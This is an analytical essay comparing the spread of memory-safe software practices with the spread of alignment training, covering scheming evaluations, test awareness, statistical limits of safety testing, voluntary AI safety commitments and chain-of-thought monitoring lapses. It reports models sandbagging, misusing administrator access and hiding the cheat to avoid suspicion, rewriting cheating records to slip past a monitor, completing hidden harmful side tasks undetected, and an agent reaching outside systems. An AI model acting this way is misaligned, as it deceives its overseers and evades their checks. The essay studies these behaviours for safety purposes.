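Outcome measures work best within a single project that keeps the same reporting rules for years and publishes the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities, their share of all vulnerabilities, and the amount of code. Android comes closest to this, but Google's figures don't fully establish what caused the improvement. For the software industry as a whole, no published figure can show whether the campaign made products safer.

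AI could greatly improve one outcome measure. A researcher could run the same version of an AI tool, for the same number of hours, on code that a project's programmers wrote in 2022 and on code they wrote in 2026. Differences in who searched for flaws, and how hard, would then not distort the comparison. Anyone could do this for open-source software, but a company with closed code would have to run the test itself or give an outsider access.

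Facts about how a company works have been more reliable measures than CVE counts because they don't depend on who is searching for bugs. One such fact is whether a product requires multi-factor authentication for administrators. But the easiest facts to check are often the least important. A security.txt file, for example, takes minutes to put up and provides little information about the code.

The share of new code in a memory-safe language is the best compromise among these. Outsiders can measure it in open-source projects, AI bug-finding doesn't distort it, and Android's experience gives good reason to think it leads to fewer memory bugs. It would be little use for judging a company that already writes everything in Java, whose worst flaws are of other kinds. Buyers of closed software would have to trust the maker's figure, though requiring all makers to use the same definition would make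 it harder to choose a flattering one. If CISA had asked every signer with C or C++ products for this figure in May 2024 and each year since, there would now be three annual figures to compare.

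## Where does the comparison with alignment training break down?

Software companies can report what share of their new code is in a memory-safe language such as Rust, but AI developers cannot report a comparable figure for scheming because nobody knows how to measure it directly. Asking for alignment training practices also differs from asking for Rust in other ways, some of which make the request easier.

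In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the comparison in print. They argue that AI developers are repeating the history of C and C++. Researchers spent decades adding defences to unsafe languages, attackers got around each one, and the only lasting solutions were to change the language or prove mathematically that code was correct. They liken a buffer overflow to prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction from its operator, because in both cases the system fails to keep data apart from commands. They also point out that developers usually add safety training after a model has learned everything else, much as companies used to add security to finished programs.

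Their argument is about engineering technique and does not address how a safer technique spreads from one company to the next. *Security Mindset*, an earlier forum essay, draws lessons for alignment from two decades of software-security failures and mentions an organisation that adopted "Secure by Design" as a principle. Nobody appears to have compared CISA's campaign with an effort to spread alignment practices, so the comparison has no published critics.

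### A compiler's rules and a laboratory's results

Apart from mistakes in "unsafe" code, engineers can explain why no program that passes the Rust compiler's checks will overflow a buffer.

Developers have no such check for a language model. They can't inspect a model and reject it for having hidden goals, because nobody knows how to reliably recognise a goal in the billions of numbers that make up the model. They have to train it and watch what it does.

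The best-known experiment on training against scheming came out in September 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran it with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming, because testers can observe an act but not an aim. Their scenarios included these:

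- The model answers a set of questions after learning that a high score will lead its developers to remove its skills and not release it.
- A programmer asks the model to fix a bug that nobody could fix, and testers watch whether it claims to have succeeded.
- The model has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit, under pressure to write down something else.
- The model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like, then has to give a copy to a safety board that may deny them.

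AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all behaved in ways consistent with scheming in controlled tests. Some test scenarios pushed the model hard towards a goal, and others gave it no goal. The researchers then trained models to reason through written rules against covert action, a method called deliberative alignment. According to AiNews, this reduced covert actions by a factor of up to 30.

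That is a large effect, though "up to" means thirty-fold was the best result. If a model had acted covertly in 9 percent of scenarios (a hypothetical rate), a thirty-fold cut would leave 0.3 percent, or 3,000 covert actions in a million similar situations. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained.

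Models also often became more aware that they were being tested, which led The Decoder to report doubts about the reliability of the results. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour reliably rose when the researchers removed this awareness. Part of the improvement therefore seems to have come from models recognising the test.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a trained model recognises 80 percent of test scenarios as tests, and that it misbehaves in 0.1 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. Testers would measure an average misbehaviour rate of 0.48 percent. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 2 percent, about four times as high.

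In March 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on where the awareness comes from. They tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several points in the training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, even though this training included no alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero in tests of engineering skill, so o3 wasn't simply calling every test an alignment test.

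The researchers use the word "metagaming" more broadly, for any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario will grade or monitor the model. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise, because the reasoning stayed about the same length in the scenario about falsifying records.

They then compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the version OpenAI released, which had been through ordinary safety training, separate from the experimental training against covert actions.

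| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying measurements | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| Impossible bug | 62.1%, then 58.3% | Not given |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

The researchers could not tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing about the grader. Both measures got worse in the last row.

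Metagaming is harmless in itself, as the researchers say, and it seems rare in practice. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, though they could only count cases where the model wrote it down. A LessWrong post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, also disputes how the researchers read their transcripts. Still, other evidence points to the same danger. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding obedience to company rules, in a model first given certain traits, widened the gap between how it behaved when watched and when unwatched.

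Alignment results may also fail to carry over from one model to another. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. In some models, about 1 percent of the text was invented documents in which AI systems reject a tempting bad option. Those models picked the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent without the documents. The rate also fell from 40 percent to 6 percent on questions drawn from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents. Much of the effect remained after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

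OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The team used 230,000 of Tice's documents, then trained the models in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. When the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, the extra documents made no significant difference on average. In chat tests, a model trained on stories of misbehaving AI did about as well as one trained on stories of well-behaved AI.

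OpenAI called these results preliminary. It tried one set of documents and deliberately left out safety training, which might have strengthened the effect. But a practice that worked on small models gave little benefit on a larger one in more realistic tests, whereas a bounds check works the same way in a student's exercise as in Android.

### What a clean test record can show

An auditor can tell which language each file in a product uses by looking at the source code. An auditor with full access to an AI developer could confirm how the company had trained a model, but would still have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it schemes. The natural way to check is to run many tests and count the failures.

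If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a clean record surprising if it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest *p* at which a clean record would not be surprising, which is very close to 3 ÷ *n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old medical "rule of three" to AI safety tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 0.03 percent.

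*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the number of failures. This assumes that the uses are independent.

| Tests, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Failures that would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
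| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed. These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But a million uses is few compared with the billions of requests that deployed models process each day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a rate of 0.03 percent, a billion requests would include 300,000 failures.

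Kaur does not conclude that tests are worthless. If a failure happens 1 percent of the time, 299 tests have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, so a clean record is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly argue in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current tests readily show that a model can do something dangerous but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the need for very many trials to 1993 work on the reliability of ordinary software.

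The limits in the table are also too low if the tests resemble one another. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the next. If 10,000 tests come in groups of 25 variants with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction divides the number of tests by 3.4. The 10,000 tests then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises from about 300 failures in a million to about 1,000. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation.

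Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to forecast rare failures from a small test set. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. The researchers estimated that chance for each request in the set, then used the highest values to project how high it would go in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. This can help developers find rare failures before the public does, but the method assumes that the test requests come from the same mixture as the real ones.

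A scheming model could break that assumption. Williams-King and colleagues compare it to malware that checks whether it is running on a security analyst's simulated computer, for instance by looking for an unusually small hard drive, and behaves harmlessly if it is. An analyst could run it a million times without seeing an attack. Kaur reaches the same conclusion mathematically. If a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, the tests are no longer independent, and running more of them can add very little.

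Google's low vulnerability rate for Rust in Android was also based on a single vulnerability, but the compiler's checks gave Google another reason to believe the rate was low. AI developers can't yet give a comparable reason to believe that a model with no failures in testing will have none outside it.

### What alignment training costs

Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system aligned the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". According to *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks people can deal with this tax by getting developers to pay it or by reducing it. CISA mostly tried to get software makers to pay the extra cost of safer software, while the engineers who built better Rust tools reduced that cost.

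Most measurements of the alignment tax cover lost performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback got worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a reasoning model on either of two sets of safety examples made it much safer but less accurate at reasoning. An earlier study had found that one of those sets could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, so the size and even the direction of the tax may depend on the model and the test.

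Researchers have since looked for ways to shrink the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model only for things that software can check. The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, so a fall from 70 problems solved out of 100 to 64 is a tax of 6 points. This counts the whole drop as an effect of safety training, but any extra training can make a model forget things. A fairer test would also train a copy of the original on unrelated material for the same length of time and compare the two trained models.

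These studies are mostly about teaching models to refuse dangerous requests. A model could learn to refuse to explain how to make a poison without becoming any more honest about its own work, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of training against deception.

Tice and colleagues came closer, since their documents covered deception and power-seeking. Their models' average score on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points from 49, though some of the loss could be chance because they trained each version only once. When OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, it found no significant difference in capability, but the alignment benefit also mostly disappeared in realistic tests.

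Among alignment practices, training with human feedback has the best claim to have recouped its cost, as Rust did at Google through faster code reviews and fewer rollbacks. It helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions, and companies adopted it without a campaign because customers wanted the result. But a model can learn to please the people who rate it without learning to be open with them.

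*The case for a negative alignment tax* presents, as the best imaginable case, a technique that removes the danger and improves capability so clearly that it becomes "competitively necessary" for every developer. No practice for countering deception appears to have a published gain like Android's.

The lack of such a gain so far is weak evidence that one won't appear. Google's engineering gains became visible about four years after it began preparing for Rust, and the experiment on training against covert actions is only about a year old. A gain is also plausible, because people who use AI to write software have to check whether its reported bug fixes work, and a model that also reported its failures would save them time. A developer could measure this by timing reviewers who don't know which version of a model wrote the code. If the saving were large, *b* in the first section would exceed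 *c*, and the developer would have a commercial reason to adopt the practice.

### A handful of developers and models that last months

CISA had to persuade thousands of software makers, and after two years its pledge had only 367 signers. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. Outsiders can also test all their leading models with the same scenarios, as the 2025 study did with models from three of the companies. A company worried about losing business to rivals (*s*) would have to watch only a few others to know whether they were keeping an agreement.

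A broken promise also matters more in a small field. If one of 367 software vendors breaks its promise, mainly its own customers suffer, but if one of five AI developers does, the agreement loses a fifth of its members and the others may feel they have to follow. Rivals can also see the drawbacks of an alignment practice more easily than its benefits. A model that scores 3 points lower on a public benchmark looks worse on the day of its release, while nobody can look up how honest it is. Rust programs rarely face such a public comparison with their C++ rivals.

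More parties would also have to cooperate than the number of developers suggests, because some companies release models that anyone can download and retrain. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a finding that further training on reasoning examples can severely damage a model's safety. A company that builds its product on a downloaded model could accidentally undo the original developer's alignment training.

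AI developers have a clear advantage because they replace their products quickly. Android will keep its old C and C++ for years, but an AI company that adopts a training practice can apply it throughout its next model, possibly within months. It may not need to train a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by training a model on a final billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after it had already trained on about 550 billion. After the usual assistant training, that model chose the misaligned answer 15.2 percent of the time, against 13.2 percent for one that had seen the documents throughout.

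Fast replacement also has a drawback. A component that Google has rewritten in Rust stays protected for as long as Google uses it, but an AI developer has to repeat alignment training and testing for every new model. Google could also leave its old C++ in place because people keep finding and fixing the bugs in it. A model retired after a year never gets such long scrutiny, and what testers learned about it may not apply to its successor. OpenAI's follow-up found that metagaming also rose during training runs more recent than o3's.

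Fixes also reach users differently. A software maker that learns of a buffer overflow can issue a patch, but customers may take months to install it. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Fixing a model can also make the next problem harder to find, whereas fixing one overflow in a program doesn't make the others harder to find. OpenAI's follow-up warns that training directly against metagaming may make a model better at avoiding detection.

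Both software and AI failures can cause harm that no later repair can undo, but researchers also worry that a single AI failure could be catastrophic, in which case a low failure rate is not reassuring. Williams-King and colleagues point to NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reduce its error rate to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in average professional code. That spending worked because NASA's engineers knew how to produce reliable code, whereas no AI developer can yet get the same assurance against scheming, however much it spends.

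### What carries over

The incentives still look much the same. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, attributes slow progress in memory safety to real costs, disruption and unclear demand from buyers. Tice and colleagues expect a similar obstacle in alignment, writing that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple and barely reduce performance. The table lists the similarities and differences.

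| | Memory safety | Alignment training | Effect on spreading an alignment practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The maker | The developer | Same |
| Who suffers without it | Customers and the public | Users and the public | Same |
| What buyers can see | Little | Little about honesty, much about performance | Harder |
| Evidence that it works | Compiler rules and Android's record | Experiments that models may recognise | Harder |
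| How an auditor checks the result | Reads the code | Infers it from behaviour | Harder |
| Gain to the firm | Large at Google | None shown for training against deception | Harder for now |
| Firms to persuade | Thousands | A few at the frontier | Easier, but each refusal matters more |
| Old products | Decades of C and C++ | Few, since new models arrive quickly | Easier, but the work repeats |
| Repair | A patch that customers install | A quick swap for hosted models, none for downloaded ones | Mixed |

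An alignment practice could spread faster than Rust if the leading developers agreed on one, but they would be much less sure that they had picked the right one. A company that switches to Rust for poor reasons still gets fewer memory-safety bugs. But if every major developer adopted a practice that taught models to hide covert behaviour from testers, their test results would improve while the danger stayed the same or grew.

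This is a reason to press for better measurement before pressing for uniform adoption, and the time for improving measurement may be limited. OpenAI's researchers are using models that still write out their metagaming to test other ways of detecting it, and they warn that models may stop writing it out.

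## How have AI developers' own safety commitments held up?

The White House collected a set of safety commitments from AI developers in 2023, before CISA launched its software pledge, and the British and South Korean governments collected another in May 2024, about two weeks after the launch. Outsiders have checked both sets, and the results look much like the software record. But neither set specified how companies should train a model. Developers have also adopted a training practice without any government asking, and it is a better guide to how such practices fare. They try to keep the grader, the software that scores a model's attempts during training, from reading the model's chain of thought.

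### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the White House's AI safety commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can do. The promises had no legal force, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

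In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws, and scored 16 companies on each. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, so a company that did the work but published nothing got no point. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

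The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Scores also differed widely between the easiest and hardest indicators.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
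| Reports what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Runs a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reports what its models can do, which also serves as marketing. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

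The commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound scored highest, averaging 92 percent, but companies that make no such models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be right. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored nothing and none of the other five scored full marks, so together they had at most 10 points, or 21 percent. Companies have reason to withhold some details, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company publicly met each indicator, though no company met all three, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

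The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged about 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual business practices already matched the commitments more closely. It is also unclear whether CISA's pledge changed what its signers did.

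None of the 30 indicators concerns how a company trains its models. The closest is a promise to advance AI safety research, so broad that almost any published research would satisfy it. One advantage of a small field is that a small team could score all 16 signers.

### The Seoul promise

The promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 went further. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies, including firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates, committed not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. Taken literally, this could require a company to stop training a model. Companies were still signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

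Each company was supposed to publish a safety policy by then, stating which risks it would consider too high. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counts twelve. Even if all twelve came from the original signers, at least four of the signers had no policy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the policies when they fell due. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it announced that most signers, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they promised. Publishing a policy, like publishing a memory-safety roadmap, is easier than following it when a model reaches one of the limits. The company itself judges whether its safeguards are sufficient at that point, so an outsider could show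 that a policy doesn't exist but would struggle to show that a company had broken one.

### Dropping a promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known policy of this kind, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

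A company that pauses alone loses business to its rivals (*s* in the first section), and the public may be no safer if those rivals carry on. This is a serious argument for letting a company drop a safety promise when a rival is close, but every leading developer can make it, so such promises would lapse when competition is strongest.

The new policy relies more on explanation. Anthropic has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, if it releases a significantly more capable model, publicly discuss how that model changes the analysis. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed under the new policy, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It nevertheless withheld the model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive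 security work. According to a footnote, the policy did not require this, so Anthropic gave up sales voluntarily, soon after dropping a rule that might have forced it to stop.

Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting its staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The check didn't work very well, and the company later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

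OpenAI, by contrast, did pause some training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal hacking tests, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still pausing some internal training when necessary and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

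These pauses probably cost OpenAI a good deal, and they are better evidence of restraint than a policy document. But they came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much as Microsoft's biggest security programme came after a breach. The written policy that was supposed to work in advance needed replacing that same summer. OpenAI also still decides when it is safe to resume. In its November post, it says there "may" be a review by an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

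### Why developers hide the reasoning from the grader

As the first section explained, penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide its cheating. The Mythos Preview system card shows the kind of evidence developers would lose. In one test, the model had to predict some data. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and built predictions from them. In its reasoning, it rejected the most accurate version because an error near zero "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and it submitted a slightly worse version that still relied on those answers. Someone who saw only the predictions could easily have taken them for honest work.

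Another Anthropic test gives some idea of what training against a monitor might do. In an April 2026 update on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic described asking the model to rewrite records of cheating so that a monitor would be less likely to notice it. With a single attempt, the monitor still raised a serious alert on every kind of cheating tested. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of them slipped below the alert level. Anthropic calls this setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train against its monitors, but a model trained against one would get far more than 50 attempts.

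In July 2025, researchers from rival companies jointly argued for protecting the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and asked developers to consider how their choices would affect it. The paper's 41 authors include eleven from Google DeepMind, five from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

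Those people signed as researchers, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. It has no deadline and no list of member companies, which makes it even looser than CISA's pledge. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly said they try to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning. Their records are the best documented, mainly because both have admitted failing to do so.

### The lapses

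Anthropic disclosed the largest known failure in its April update. The company wrote that it does not train against the chain of thought, with two exceptions. It had filtered some training examples from earlier models using software that could read their reasoning, and a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts. The affected attempts involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small amount of science and mathematics.

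Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, lists two earlier cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI then disclosed a case of its own.

| Model | What went wrong | Share of training attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this | Not given |
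| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Another technical error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some of OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning | 1.5% |

Redwood guessed that a few hours of work would have exposed the 8 percent error, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough to build a process that somewhat reliably prevented it. It suggested having someone read exactly what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen attempts. If 8 percent of attempts have the error, a sample of that size has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it completely (0.92¹⁰⁰). The smaller Opus 4.6 error would have been much harder to find this way, since 100 samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including it.

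Redwood's main complaint was therefore about management. Many teams build training tasks, and Redwood suspected that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on readable reasoning in its safety arguments, and so may take more care with the safeguards it does rely on. That explains the lapses but doesn't excuse them, because Anthropic had noticed one such error in Opus 4.6 and still trained Mythos Preview with another.

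It is much harder to tell whether the error did any damage, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't know. To check whether the model's choice of words carried hidden information, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. The two copies did about equally well at mathematics, so the model probably wasn't relying on a hidden code for that work. This doesn't show that the model writes down everything a monitor would need.

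In a different, more worrying test, Anthropic gave models an ordinary task and a harmful side task and told them to finish both without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and under 1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. When the two older models had more time to think, they mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt and the monitor caught them, while Mythos Preview kept it out of its reasoning.

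A model trained to avoid incriminating sentences might behave like this. But the same error affected the two older models, which kept giving themselves away, so the error alone can't easily explain the difference. Mythos Preview may be better at following the instruction to be discreet.

### OpenAI's lapse and its outside review

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a tool to scan its past training runs and found that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publishing them, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence.

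OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't. OpenAI's measure of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company repeated the training of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got the same result.

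Redwood mostly agreed, estimating that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining doubt is about rare effects. The graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 percent of attempts. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked it down only then, this would happen about 15 times in every million attempts. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's comparison of graders could not have detected such a small difference, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning stayed just as readable otherwise.

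Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3 percent. OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately let graders influence the reasoning. Nearly all of these experiments affected more attempts than the training of any released model had. The properties OpenAI measured barely changed, but Redwood wanted similar experiments on rare admissions of bad intent, which training might remove more quickly.

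The review is encouraging. Redwood found that the draft left out facts it needed, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Nothing like this seems to have happened under CISA's pledge. But the review still depends heavily on trust. Redwood wrote that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence. OpenAI also withheld the total size of its training runs, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood would have needed that figure to work out how much pressure the model had been under.

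These disclosures make Anthropic and OpenAI look worse than developers that have disclosed nothing, but that comparison is unfair because a company that never checks its training runs won't find any lapses to report.

### Keeping the practice while the reasoning gets harder to read

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI had written that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", though it warned that this might not last. It acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

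OpenAI called the decrease in Astra's monitorability "substantial" in the model card. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported this and noted that OpenAI's own researchers had co-signed the 2025 paper. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the decline appeared at most output lengths.

OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and the evasion happened mostly when testers asked for it. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the monitor works on each model. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If the monitor caught 40 cases for Astra, Astra might have misbehaved 50 times with the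 monitor working equally well, or 100 times with the monitor working half as well. The second possibility needs ruling out because OpenAI had just reported that Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

OpenAI wrote that preserving readable reasoning remained a "core goal" of its research. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. They also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits that would block a model from going further. OpenAI presented all this as early guidance, and it covers only reinforcement learning.

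A developer can support the practice of not grading a model's reasoning, follow it nearly all the time, and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor. Redwood's review describes two ways this could happen. Training a model's answers to look good can also change its reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning. Developers also train new models on text written by older ones, so if an older model leaves things out, a new one may learn to leave things out too. Redwood thinks either could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on that one practice.

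A model's design could also affect how easily people can follow its reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra has a "looped" design, which passes input through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed that other companies might copy the design and go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to read.

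Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, made this point to Pachocki, replying that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". Fortune reports that he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. The looped design is more efficient, so a company that refuses to use it puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that adopt it. Keeping a grader from reading the reasoning is a smaller sacrifice, yet the two best-documented developers still had lapses. An agreement that covered only graders would leave out the harder commitment, which is to forgo the looped design.

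In November OpenAI wrote that it now evaluates, both during training and before deployment, how easy its models are to monitor. This tests the outcome that the practice is meant to protect. But OpenAI had already measured a substantial decline in how easy Astra was to monitor, and it released the model anyway, with extra monitoring.

### What the law reaches

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released to outside users. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

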